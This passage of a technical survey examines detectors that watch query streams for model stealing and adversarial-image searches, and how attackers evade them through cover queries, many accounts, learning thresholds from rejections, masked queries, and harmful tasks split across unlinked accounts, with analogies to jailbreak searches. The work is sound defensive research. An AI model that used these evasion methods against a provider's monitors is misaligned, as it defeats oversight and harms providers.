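Suppose we accept that a detector makes copying ten times more expensive. Whether this stops anyone depends on what the copy is worth and what a query costs. If the copy is worth *V* and each query costs *q*, copying still pays as long as

*V* > *Nq* / (1 − *p*)

leaving aside the cost of training. *V* can't be much higher than what the attacker would have to spend to get an equally good model in some other way.

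The Amazon prices that Yuan and colleagues used for their estimate come to about 25 cents per thousand queries. At that price, a Knockoff Nets attack with 50,000 queries costs $12.50. If 90% of the queries sent are cover, the attack costs $125, and at 99% it costs $1,250. Having people label the same images at five cents each would cost $2,500, so copying would still be cheaper even with 99% cover. But 90% cover would raise the cost of the ES Attack from about $30,000 to $300,000, which is surely more than a digit classifier is worth.

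A tenfold price increase therefore mostly deters attacks that were already expensive. The cheap attacks use natural images, and they were also the hardest for early detectors to catch. Raising the price of every query would make honest customers pay more too, so it would be better to raise it only for people who seem to be copying the model.

### Making suspicious users do more work

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed making users solve a computational puzzle before they see each batch of answers, with harder puzzles for users who seem to be learning unusually much about the model. The provider never has to decide that anyone is an attacker, so a false alarm delays a user rather than banning them.

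The puzzle comes from HashCash, a system that Bitcoin later adopted. The provider sends a string of characters, and the user has to find an ending that makes the whole string's hash, a scrambled summary of fixed length, begin with *k* zeros in binary. This takes 2*ᵏ* attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The provider can check the solution with a single computation.

To set *k*, the provider estimates how much each query reveals, using a measure from differential privacy, the mathematical study of how much published answers reveal about the data behind them. It trains 50 or 250 separate models, called teachers, on its training data and has them vote on each query. The answer reveals little if nearly all the teachers agree, and more if they are divided. The provider adds up these estimates for each user, compares the total with what an ordinary user would have accumulated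 after the same number of queries, and uses the difference to set the difficulty of the next puzzle.

The table shows how long it took to get all the answers with and without the puzzles. The last column gives the accuracy of each copy trained on those answers, including the one trained on the ordinary user's answers.

| Classifier | User and images | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Increase | Accuracy of copy |
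|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary user | 10,000 | 74 | 84 | 1.1 times | 98.4% |
| Digits | Knockoff Nets, unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 | 21,283 | 289 times | 98.7% |
| Digits | Attack with synthetic images | 2 million | 14,375 | 276,904 | 19 times | 95.2% |
| House numbers | Ordinary user | 24,000 | 833 | 859 | 1.03 times | 95.6% |
| House numbers | Knockoff Nets, unrelated photographs | 24,000 | 833 | 33,413 | 40 times | 92.5% |
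| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 1.2 times | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch, ordinary images | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 1.2 times | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets, related photographs | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 174 times | 87.8% |

According to the paper's summary, the increase is up to 100 times for attackers and less than twice for ordinary users. The results are better than that for some attacks, and Knockoff Nets, which PRADA almost entirely missed, becomes one of the slowest attacks.

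The attacks still take little computing time in absolute terms. The 289-fold increase on digits comes to about six hours, and the copy is as good as before. On CIFAR-10 the attacker needs about 24 hours, which would cost $24 even at a dollar an hour. The provider could make the puzzles much harder with little effect on the ordinary users in the table, who all sent random images of the same kind as the training data. Honest customers with unusual images would notice the change, but the experiments included none. A company's queries about foreign traffic signs might well cause as much disagreement among the teachers as an attacker's do.

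The scheme does little to stop attackers who have ordinary images. The MixMatch attack took only 3% to 24% longer on the three classifiers, and its copies were 91.7% to 99.5% accurate. Dziedzic's team acknowledges that the attack is strong but points out that attackers may not be able to collect enough suitable images.

The team also tested two adaptive attackers. One chose the queries the model seemed most certain about, which made the puzzles easier but in most cases made the copy worse. The other knew exactly how hard a puzzle the provider would set for each ordinary image, but gained little because the difficulty hardly varied. The puzzles for ordinary queries were already easy, and neither attacker could make them much easier.

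### Delay and extra accounts

Waiting does not by itself help an attacker evade PRADA, VarDetect, HODA or the decision-tree detector, because these detectors count queries rather than measure time. It does help if the provider deletes old records. The provider has some reason to delete them, since PRADA needs up to about 30 megabytes of storage for a single client who has sent 6,000 traffic-sign images.

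Dilution also slows the attack. If a service allows 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 50,000 queries takes 50 days, or 500 days if 90% of the traffic is cover queries. The provider may have replaced the model by then.

Extra accounts are a more serious problem. Juuti and colleagues concede in two sentences that an attacker with enough accounts can get around PRADA. They do not say how many that takes, but PRADA's design implies a small number. PRADA tests an account only after collecting more than 100 distances from it, so it would never test any of 16 accounts that sent 100 queries each. Those 16 accounts could replace the 14,274 cover queries in the Papernot attack on digits. VarDetect and HODA, set to examine 100 queries at a time, would miss an attack of 50,000 queries spread over slightly more than 500 accounts.

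Whether extra accounts are cheaper than cover queries depends on the price of each. At 100 queries per account, 90% cover means paying for 900 extra queries for each account the attacker would otherwise have opened. Those queries cost about 23 cents at the prices above, so cover is cheaper if an account costs more than that. At one cent per query, the break-even price of an account is $9. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues assume that each account is tied to an email address or a phone number. An email address costs almost nothing and a phone number costs a little more, so the choice of which to require affects security more than most adjustments to the detector would.

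None of the teams behind these four detectors tested them against one attacker using several accounts. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *SAME* that keeping a history for each user cannot stop such a distributed attack, which is their main objection to the approach.

The puzzle scheme is also weak against attackers who split their queries across accounts. Dziedzic's team replies that the attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account. But the team suggests making the work grow exponentially with the gap between a user's total and the ordinary one, so splitting would greatly reduce the work. If the gap on a single account made the puzzles a million times harder, dividing it evenly among ten accounts would make them only about four times harder, because the tenth root of a million is about 4. The team suggests setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, so that splitting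 would gain the attacker nothing, but leaves the idea to future work.

SAME judges each query separately, so it needs no query history. It hides parts of an image and reconstructs it with a neural network trained on the target's own training images. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training images. Slightly altered training images are still easy to reconstruct, so SAME also passes the reconstruction to a second classifier and checks whether its answer differs from the target's. The provider can refuse to answer suspicious queries or attach a puzzle to them.

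Because SAME ignores query history, the number of accounts an attacker uses doesn't matter, but SAME also loses most of the evidence. On digits, it wrongly flagged only 1.3% of ordinary queries at a threshold that caught 95% of Knockoff Nets queries. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 6,000 attack queries, catching 95% of the Knockoff Nets queries meant flagging 44% of ordinary ones, and catching 95% of the altered real images meant flagging 57%. HODA, which used 100 queries from the same account, had caught both types of attacker on CIFAR-10 with almost no false alarms. Xie's team does not report how SAME performs against an attacker who knows how it works.

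## Tests on a related problem: detecting the search for adversarial images

Most attackers in the last two sections came from the teams that built the detectors. Outsiders have tested query monitors much harder in research on adversarial images. An adversarial image is a picture with a change so small that people barely notice it, but which makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Given a picture *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker wants a picture *x′* such that

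*f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* and ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

where *f* is the classifier, ‖*x′* − *x*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest change allowed. If size means the largest change to any one pixel, *ε* = 0.05 lets each pixel move by at most 5% of its range.

An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can calculate which pixels to change, but one who sees only its answers has to search, by sending slightly altered pictures and using each answer to choose the next alteration. The alterations have to be small because answers to very different pictures don't show which way to alter the current one. The attacker therefore sends long runs of nearly identical pictures. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of benign images.

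Searching for an adversarial image is more like searching for a jailbreak than copying a model is. In both searches, the attacker wants one input that works and learns from each failure what to try next, whereas a copier wants thousands of answers and can use almost any of them. An attacker looking for an adversarial image or a jailbreak can also search on a substitute model and hope the result works on the target.

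Searches for adversarial images are in one respect easier to detect than searches for jailbreaks. The attacker has to stay close to the original picture, so similar queries are hard to avoid, while someone looking for a jailbreak can reword a request completely. If similarity detectors fail on images, they are probably even less likely to work against jailbreaks.

### Counting near-copies

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built what they believed was the first detector for this search. It stores each account's recent queries and compares each new query with the 50 most similar. If the average distance is below a threshold, the provider closes the account. The detector measures distance with a similarity encoder, like the one SEAT later used, which is trained to treat rotated, shifted or brightened versions of an image as nearly the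 same. At the chosen threshold, the detector would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if someone sent them in random order.

An attacker can replace a closed account, so the team counted how many accounts it took to make one adversarial image. On CIFAR-10, two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one needed 6,377 accounts and the other 288. Both made about 51 queries per account, so the detector was flagging accounts almost as soon as it had 50 earlier queries to compare.

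Chen's team then tried to beat the detector with what they called query blinding, which alters each query so that it looks unlike the others while the classifier's answer stays useful. Changing the brightness worked for 55% of pictures and took 264 accounts. The best version, a neural network trained to alter pictures heavily without changing their classification, worked for 76% and took 97 accounts. The same attack would have needed only 12 accounts against a simpler detector that compared pixels directly, so the encoder increased the number of accounts needed about eightfold.

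These figures depended on how slow the attacks of 2019 were. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six attacks, most of them newer, against the same detector. With no disguise, the attacks succeeded for 98% to 100% of pictures and used 2 to 21 accounts each. The two fastest had the easier goal of causing any wrong answer, but those that forced a particular answer still needed at most 21 accounts.

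Li and colleagues also tested Chen's detector and PRADA against attackers who open a new account after each ban. The success rates of the eight attacks ranged from 85% to 100%, and neither detector lowered any of them. The detectors flagged only about 1% to 2% of the attack queries, and the classifier answered the rest.

### Matching fingerprints across all accounts

Blacklight, the detector that Li's team built in response, compares each picture with every recent picture from any account, so it works without linking an attacker's accounts to each other. It reduces each picture to a fingerprint to make so many comparisons practical.

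1. It adds a secret pattern to the pixel values and rounds them coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the picture and computes a hash at each position.
3. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.
4. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any one earlier picture, the system refuses to classify the new one.

The team ran eight attacks on four classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within 2 to 8 queries, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, the same attacks succeeded on 89% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images.

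False alarms were rare but increased when benign pictures resembled one another. The false positive rate was below 0.1% on the classifiers' own test data, averaged 0.37% on sets of 80,000 Flickr photographs found with the same keyword, and reached 1.74% on video frames, after the team removed exact duplicates. Facebook handles 300 million images a day, according to the paper, so a 0.37% rate would mean more than a million wrongly rejected pictures a day. The true rate would probably be higher, because each picture would have far more earlier ones to match. However, wrongly rejecting a picture does much less harm than wrongly closing an account.

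Li's team also tried to get past Blacklight. Their strongest attacker knew every setting except the secret values and changed each query enough to alter all of its hashes. These changes evaded detection but were so large that the answers no longer guided the search, and the attack never succeeded. Another attacker stopped at each rejection and waited for the provider to clear the stored fingerprints. With daily clearing, the fastest attack would have taken about three years. The team concluded that attackers could not both evade detection and make progress, though they admitted that Blacklight was "not future-proof".

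### What a rejection gives away

Feng and colleagues showed a year later that attackers could do both. In their strategy, OARS, the attacker learns from the detector's rejections how different queries have to be, then makes them only slightly more different than that. Blacklight tolerates 25 matching hashes out of 50, but Li's strongest attacker had altered every hash, so it probably changed its pictures much more than it had to.

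The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among six attacks, each tried on 100 inputs. PIHA is another fingerprint detector for images, and IIoT-SDA protects a classifier that recognizes malware. In the middle column, the attacker transforms queries at random, as in the simpler kind of query blinding.

| Detector | Data | Unmodified attacks | Random transformations | OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
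| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0–33% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet (varied photographs) | 0% | 0–25% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight | CelebaHQ (faces) | 0% | 0–14% | 73–100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 0–35% | 67–99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0–28% | 0–22% | 46–100% |
| PIHA | CelebaHQ | 0–39% | 0% | 70–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 0–91% | 0–14% | 30–100% |

The highest figure in each range matters most, because an attacker can choose the best attack. In every row, the best attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. In a larger trial against Blacklight, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, success rates ranged from 83% to 99%.

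Evasion was also cheap. One attack needed about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 against Blacklight, and the extra queries would cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest reported cost increase was about $18 per image, on ImageNet.

In general, a system that visibly rejects queries reveals its own rule, because the attacker learns from each response whether the last query was too similar to an earlier one. Blacklight's secret values stayed secret throughout, but the attacker only needed to know roughly how far apart the queries had to be, which anyone who can send queries can measure.

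Chen's team had anticipated part of this problem. They calculated that an attacker could learn at most about 5.6 bits about the encoder from each closed account, and suggested delaying bans so that attackers could not tell which query had caused them. Blacklight rejects single queries instead, because new accounts are cheap and a rejection hurts innocent customers less than a ban. Both are good reasons, but rejection lets attackers probe with almost no penalty, since they lose one query instead of an account. Language models that refuse a request and let the user try again reveal information in a similar way.

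Feng's team tried several repairs. A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the attacker measured the new threshold and spread the queries further apart. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives formal limits on the trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives. When Feng's team replaced the fingerprint with each of two well-known image hashes, one attack still succeeded 99% and 96% of the time. When they ran Blacklight and PIHA together, attacks still succeeded 63% to 95% of the time.

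In one early test on text, an attack that replaces words with synonyms fooled a classifier of film reviews every time without Blacklight and never with it. A version using the OARS idea succeeded 78% of the time, but had to change 20% of the words on average, which readers might well notice. Feng and colleagues call this result preliminary.

### Hiding the rejection, and learning on both sides

One remedy is to give suspicious queries a wrong answer instead of announcing that they were rejected. Feng and colleagues pointed out that an attacker may be able to recognize random answers statistically, and that a wrong answer to an unaltered picture gives the attacker a mistake without any need to alter the picture.

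Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, tested a more careful version. Their detector compares each query with the last one it judged to be part of an attack. If the two are close enough, the system returns the classifier's second choice instead of its first. The detector sets this threshold using reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and reward. The attacker uses the same method to tune the search and, where necessary, the disguise.

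The next table shows success rates on a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier, over 100 trials of up to 5,000 queries each. BAGS tries random changes, while HSJA estimates the slope near the boundary between two classes.

| Attack and detector | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, fixed detector | 0% | 7% |
| Attack trained against the fixed detector | 93% | 85% |
| Standard attack, detector trained against it | 0% | 0% |
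| Attack trained against that detector | 30% | 2% |
| Detector retrained against that attack | 0% | 0% |

The result depends heavily on which side adapted last. The attacker gained much less in the second round than in the first. When both sides learned at the same time, the attacker's best results were 5% and 23%. HSJA reached 36% on handwritten digits in the same setting.

The team also ran Blacklight with its rejections hidden. This helped against OARS, which then succeeded only 1% of the time with BAGS and 50% with HSJA. But the team's own learning attack succeeded 98% of the time with BAGS and 78% with HSJA, because it could learn from the classifier's answers alone. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks can also bypass even the leading defense among those that slightly change the scores a classifier returns.

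The experiment's setup favored the detector in two ways and the attacker in one. Half of the simulated traffic came from the attacker, whereas attack queries on a real service would be rare among benign ones. The detector could also train against the same attack it would face, which a provider can do only after noticing that attack. The setup favored the attacker because the limit of 5,000 queries did not count those used for training, so the learned attacks needed more queries than were counted.

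### The 2026 re-evaluation

By 2025, papers on several new detectors had reported that OARS never succeeded against them. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested three of these detectors in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026) and found a way to evade each one.

GWAD compares each query with the one before, since different attacks change their pictures in characteristic ways. The original tests measured the overall size of a change and did not include attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel (*ε*). A standard attack of that kind succeeded for 64% of pictures with *ε* = 0.01 and for over 99% with *ε* = 0.05. At *ε* = 0.05, GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries.

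QPA links similar queries into graphs and uses each graph's shape to detect attacks. Its designers had also mostly tested the other measure of change. With the new measure, a standard attack succeeded for 32.5% of pictures even though QPA flagged 98% of its queries, so a high detection rate per query did not guarantee protection. A stronger setting of the same attack succeeded for 59.5% of pictures, and for 67.5% after four restarts, each with an empty history. QPA's designers had estimated that an attacker would need 333 days on average if the provider cleared the history daily, but the first run and four restarts would take five days on that schedule.

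AdvQDet was the hardest to beat. It compares pictures using a version of CLIP, a large image-recognition network, trained to resist small alterations. When a query looks suspicious, the system repeats the answer it gave to the most similar earlier picture. OARS failed completely because AdvQDet flagged every query after the third, so the attacker had no boundary to measure. Ali and colleagues therefore devised DazzlePatch, an attack that surrounds the picture with different scenery in each query. When changes to the picture were limited to 0.05, as AdvQDet's designers had done, the attack succeeded for 21% of 200 pictures in one run and 39% after nine restarts. It reached 75.5% only after 21 restarts with the limit raised to 0.09.

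The team then added a defense that randomly crops and resizes each picture before the system examines it. This cut the attack's success rate from 75.5% to 49.0%. The paper describes the cut as "up to 26.5%", meaning percentage points, so the defense stopped about a third of the attacks that had succeeded. Cropping is especially suited to countering this attack because it removes some of the added scenery. When the attacker adjusted to the defense and sent up to 5,000 queries instead of 700, the success rate in a single run rose from 11% to 17%.

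The AdvQDet paper did not report a false positive rate. Ali's team tested the system on German road signs and found that it mistook between 0.5% and 73% of benign images for near-copies of a different sign, depending on the sign. With a looser similarity threshold, the range was 16% to 100%. Because the system returns the label of the earlier image, a false positive could cause it to label one speed limit sign as another.

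### Who broke the detectors

The teams that broke these detectors had not built them, and they questioned the designers' assumptions, including those about how many queries an attack takes, whether a rejection is harmless and how to measure a change.

Blacklight, published in 2022, kept its near-perfect record for about a year, as did GWAD and QPA, both published in 2025. These intervals reflect the pace of academic publishing more than how quickly a motivated attacker could work. The published results may also make detectors look weaker than they are, since researchers who try to break a detector and fail seldom publish the attempt.

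The latest defenses have not yet gone through the same process. *The Adaptive Arms Race* and the 2026 re-evaluation each propose a repair that only its inventors have attacked. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) introduces another detector and reports that OARS evades it only by adding so much noise that the attack no longer serves its purpose. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would have to do the same, much as Li's team argued for Blacklight.

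## What can be proved about detection from queries

The results so far come from testing particular attacks against particular detectors, so a better attack or detector could overturn any of them. A proof avoids this problem as long as its assumptions hold, and most proofs in this field establish limits on what detectors can do. How much those limits matter depends on how many queries the attacker needs and what the provider can see besides the queries.

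### How many attack queries can hide

Suppose that ordinary queries are drawn from a distribution *P* and attack queries from a distribution *Q*. An attacker mixes attack queries with cover queries drawn from *P*, so that each of the *n* queries in the stream has probability *ρ* of being an attack query. We can work out in three steps how well a detector can tell this stream from *n* ordinary queries.

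1. Whatever rule the detector uses, its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of stream. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that any one event has under the two.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation distance to √(*K*/2), where *K* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For independent queries, the divergence of the whole stream is *n* times the divergence of a single query.
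3. For a single query, the divergence is at most Σ (*M*(*x*) − *P*(*x*))² / *P*(*x*), where *M* is the mixture of cover and attack queries and the sum runs over all possible queries *x*. Since *M* − *P* = *ρ*(*Q* − *P*), this sum equals *ρ*²*χ²*, with *χ²* = Σ (*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*))² / *P*(*x*).

Together, the steps give

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ √(*nρ*²*χ²* / 2)

The stream contains about *k* = *ρn* attack queries. If the attacker wants to keep the gap between the two rates below some value *g*, it is enough to send no more than

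*k* = *g* √(2*n* / *χ²*)

With *n* = 1,000,000, *χ²* = 1 and *g* = 0.1, an attacker can hide about 141 attack queries. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would then catch at most 11% of such attackers.

The quantity *χ²* measures how unusual the attack queries are. If they all concern a subject that makes up a share *s* of ordinary traffic, and are otherwise typical of that subject, then *χ²* = 1/*s* − 1. So *χ²* is 1 when the subject makes up half of ordinary traffic. When it makes up 1%, *χ²* is 99 and only 14 queries can hide in the million. If the attack queries are a kind that ordinary users never send, *χ²* is infinite and the formula does not guarantee that any of them can hide.

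The formula assumes the detector has unlimited computing power, exact knowledge of both distributions and a correct record of which queries belong together. Real detectors have less, so the limit holds for them too. Other assumptions favor the attacker. The formula assumes perfect cover queries, which Juuti's team never achieved against PRADA. It also assumes the queries are independent, but many attackers use each answer to choose the next query, and the resulting near-copies give the detector extra evidence. Finally, it assumes the detector has no evidence from outside the queries, such as payment details.

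An attacker who sends many more queries than the formula allows risks being detected, at least by a very good detector. A detector given both distributions could score each query by *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) and add up the scores. An attack that makes up *k* of *n* queries would raise the total by *k*√(*χ²*/*n*) standard deviations. With *χ²* = 1, that is 0.14 for 141 queries in a million but 5 for 5,000 queries.

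The number of attack queries that can go undetected grows only with the square root of the total number of queries. If an attacker can hide about 141 attack queries among one million, they can hide about 200 among two million. To stay undetected, an attacker therefore has to send attack queries at a lower rate as the total grows.

### Copying compared with splitting a task

Solving the formula for stream length gives the number of queries an attacker must send in total to hide *k* attack queries. With *χ²* = 1 and *g* = 0.1, that number is 50*k*².

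Even the simplest models take hundreds of queries to copy. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) copied most halfspaces, which are classifiers that divide their inputs along a flat boundary, with about 900 queries each. That cost 9 cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. When the service randomly changed some of its answers, copying took about 36,500 queries, or $3.65.

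| Attack | Attack queries | Stream needed to hide them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful task split into four requests | 4 | 800 |
| Jailbreak search limited to twelve queries | 12 | 7,200 |
| Copying a halfspace | 900 | 40.5 million |
| Copying an image classifier with Knockoff Nets | 50,000 | 125 billion |
| Copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 | 16 million | 13 quadrillion |

At the earlier price of 25 cents per thousand queries, the stream for Knockoff Nets would cost about $31 million, and the stream for the split task would cost 20 cents. Streams of these sizes guarantee the attacker's safety from every possible detector. Real detectors are weaker than the ideal one, so an attacker may need much less cover.

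The attacker may not need to send any cover queries. If the provider cannot link the attacker's accounts, the attack queries are mixed in with everyone else's, and *n* becomes the traffic of the whole service. For a subject that makes up a small share of traffic, the formula then implies that *k* attack queries can hide among about 50*k*² ordinary queries on the same subject, however rare the subject is. Four attack queries would need about 800 ordinary ones from other users. A popular service probably receives that many on most subjects within days, though perhaps not on the most specialized ones.

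Someone copying a model can also avoid detection by making *χ²* smaller. If the attack queries come from the same distribution as ordinary ones, *χ²* is zero and the attack can't be detected from the queries, however many are sent. But ordinary queries usually reveal less about the model. A copier who can choose any query needs roughly *d* log(1/*ε*) of them to learn a halfspace with *d* input features to within an error *ε*, but roughly *d*/*ε* if the queries are random. With a single feature and an error of 0.001, a binary search takes about ten queries, while random querying takes about a thousand.

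Chandrasekaran's team saw the same pattern when they tested defenses that alter the answers. One defense, which altered answers depending on the query, worked well against attackers who chose informative queries but not against a learner that used random ones. The team suspects that a provider may have to give up some accuracy to prevent copying.

### Models that random queries cannot teach

Some models are impossible to learn efficiently from random queries. A provider might hope to protect these models by detecting the unusual queries a copier would have to send.

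*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) makes this hope precise. An observational defense tries to detect model stealing by analyzing the distribution of a client's queries, as PRADA does. It is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from reverse engineering the model. A defense with both properties would protect a model that is hard to learn from random examples, roughly because it would allow only queries that resemble ordinary ones, and an attacker could not learn enough from those.

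But queries can look random without being random. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) starts with the example of a biologist whose laboratory is open to onlookers. The biologist wants to choose experiments that reveal how a molecule behaves to the biologist but not to the onlookers. The onlookers see every experiment and result, so they always learn something. Covert learning requires that they learn no more than they could have from random examples.

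The formal definition requires the learner to end up with a model close to the best one in its chosen class. It also requires an efficient program, called a simulator, that uses only random examples to produce fake records of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from real ones. When the learner is stealing a model, the observer is the provider's detector. The provider already knows the model, so keeping it secret from the detector doesn't matter, but the queries also have to look random, which defeats the detector.

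The method relies on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, you are told whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of the answers are wrong. Simple algebra would reveal the secret if every answer were correct, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it with the errors, and the answers look like coin flips. Cryptographers use this apparent difficulty to build encryption schemes.

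Canetti and Karchmer use the same difficulty to disguise queries, in four steps.

1. The learner sends random inputs and records the model's answers.
2. To ask about a particular input *q*, the learner adds together a secret selection of those random inputs, bit by bit, so that 1 + 1 = 0. It then flips some bits at random. The result is a mask.
3. The learner sends *q* plus the mask. To an observer who does not know the selection, this looks like another random input.
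4. The learner uses the recorded answers to remove the effect of the mask from the new answer.

The last step is easiest if the model is a parity function, whose output depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. For such a function *f*, *f*(*q* + *a* + *b*) = *f*(*q*) + *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), so the learner can subtract the known answers for *a* and *b*, and the flipped bits do little harm if there are few enough of them. A decision tree lacks this property, and the learner cannot recover the answer to any single query. It can still combine the answers to many masked queries to find which small groups of features most affect the tree's output, and build a copy from those.

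Karchmer's theorem follows from attacks of this kind. It covers any model that can be computed by a decision tree whose size is at most polynomial in the number of input features. If an efficient observational defense for such a model meets a basic form of completeness, it cannot be sound. The theorem assumes that Learning Parity with Noise is subexponentially hard, meaning that even algorithms with running times well beyond any polynomial cannot solve it.

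The attack does not depend on how the detector works, so the attacker does not have to learn from rejections, as OARS does. The limit on hidden queries covers only a small number of attack queries. The theorem is much stronger in this respect, because every query needed to make the copy can be hidden, though only from detectors that run in a reasonable time. A detector with unlimited computing power could solve the parity problem and identify the masked queries.

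### Why this leaves large neural networks open

A neural network can compute a small decision tree, so no efficient defense of this kind can protect every neural network. A defense could still exist for a particular image classifier or language model, since nobody has shown that a small decision tree can do what these models do.

The theorem also makes an unrealistic assumption about ordinary traffic. In Canetti and Karchmer's result for decision trees, ordinary inputs are strings of random bits. Karchmer extended the method to some distributions in which the features are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1, though only for functions that depend on very few features. Neighboring pixels in photographs and neighboring words in prose depend heavily on one another, so a masked prompt would be gibberish that any provider could spot.

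The proof also doesn't show that the attack would be affordable. It guarantees only that the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial, which can still be far more than anyone would pay for. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Quantum Learning*, note that researchers have found few new covert learning algorithms since 2021. They suggest that the strict definition and the need for hardness assumptions may be the reason. A copier could succeed without meeting the full definition, because it only has to avoid triggering an alarm.

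The question may hardly matter for many large networks. Covert learning is useful only when random examples teach too little. Otherwise, as Anand's team points out, the learner can query at random. An attacker with enough ordinary images, like the one who used MixMatch, doesn't need cryptography. The question remains open for networks with an ability that their ordinary answers don't reveal. A language model that withholds an ability from most users might be one, but there is no proof either way.

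### Similarity detectors and false alarms

Detectors such as Blacklight look for near-copies. A stricter definition of "near" lets more attack queries through, and a looser one flags more unrelated pictures. Hooda and colleagues studied this trade-off mathematically.

In the simplest model, the detector rounds every pixel value and flags a picture if all the rounded values match those of an earlier picture. The attacker adds random noise to each value and escapes detection if even one rounds differently. The printed formula instead uses the chance that *every* value rounds differently, which leaves the limit valid but much looser than it could be. For a CIFAR-10 picture whose 3,072 values all lie in the middle of their rounding intervals, the detector catches 99.8% of queries when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 rounding steps, but only 7% when it is 0.15. Exact matching is very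 fragile, which is presumably why Blacklight requires only about half of its hashes to match.

Their general theorem covers detectors that convert pictures to numerical features and flag any two whose features lie within a threshold *τ*. Suppose the features never shrink distances by more than a factor *K*_L or stretch them by more than *K*_U. A flagged attack query must then lie within *τ*/*K*_L of the original picture. The threshold cannot be very large either, because it would then cover most pairs of unrelated pictures. If *f* is the false positive rate and *D* the average distance between two natural pictures, *τ* is at most *K*_U*D*/(1 − *f*). For random noise *δ* this gives

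detection rate ≤ Pr( ‖*δ*‖ ≤ (*K*_U / *K*_L) × *D* / (1 − *f*) )

The limit is correct but weak. Because *K*_U/*K*_L is at least 1, the limit has little effect until the attacker's noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures, and the attacks in the last section used much smaller changes. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to zero barely changes the right-hand side, although a provider would care a great deal about that difference. The theorem also defines a false positive for a single pair of pictures. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a new picture compared with a million independent earlier ones would set off a false alarm 63% of the time.

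In experiments, Hooda's team tried many thresholds for Blacklight and PIHA, using up to a million images to measure false positives. Every increase in detection brought more false positives, and larger noise made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01.

Adding noise also weakens the attack, because queries that are farther apart give a worse estimate of which way to change the picture. In the tests, the resulting changes were less effective at misleading the classifier. A similarity detector therefore works only if no amount of noise is both large enough to evade it and small enough to keep the attack useful. OARS usually found such an amount for Blacklight and PIHA.

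SEAT detects model stealing by looking for queries that are near-copies of each other, so it depends on the same similarity. According to Hooda and colleagues, it can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to steal one model.

### Not knowing who combines the answers

A split task is the hardest case for a detector, because the task needs few requests and each may be a common one. Sun and colleagues studied what a provider can do when it sees every request but not what happens to the answers.

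They distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can tie together, for example through an account, timing or network routing. An access coalition is the set of requests whose answers end up with the same party. The two groupings can differ because one attacker may use many accounts that the provider cannot link, and one account may serve several unrelated people.

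Their central argument compares two cases. Suppose a harmful task needs the answers to requests A, B and C, and three accounts send one request each. The accounts could belong to one attacker, who combines the answers, or to three strangers who never meet. The provider's records contain the same requests from the same accounts in the same order in both cases, so a detector can't tell the cases apart and makes the same decision at every step. If it allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first case and nothing harmful happens in the second.

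A more capable model would not help. The provider could score each request for risk, summarize the history, or inspect the answer before releasing it, but these all depend on the same requests, so the results would be the same in both worlds. The provider could tell the worlds apart only with outside information, such as proof that two accounts share an owner.

The provider can still stop an attack by refusing one of the parts to everyone. The cheapest part to refuse is the one that the fewest benign users want. Suppose the provider is willing to refuse *B* benign requests, and *D* is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task in this way. If each attacker gets one attempt per part and nothing distinguishes an attacker's request from a benign one for the same part, then the best possible defense leaves the attacker a success rate of

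1 − *B*/*D*

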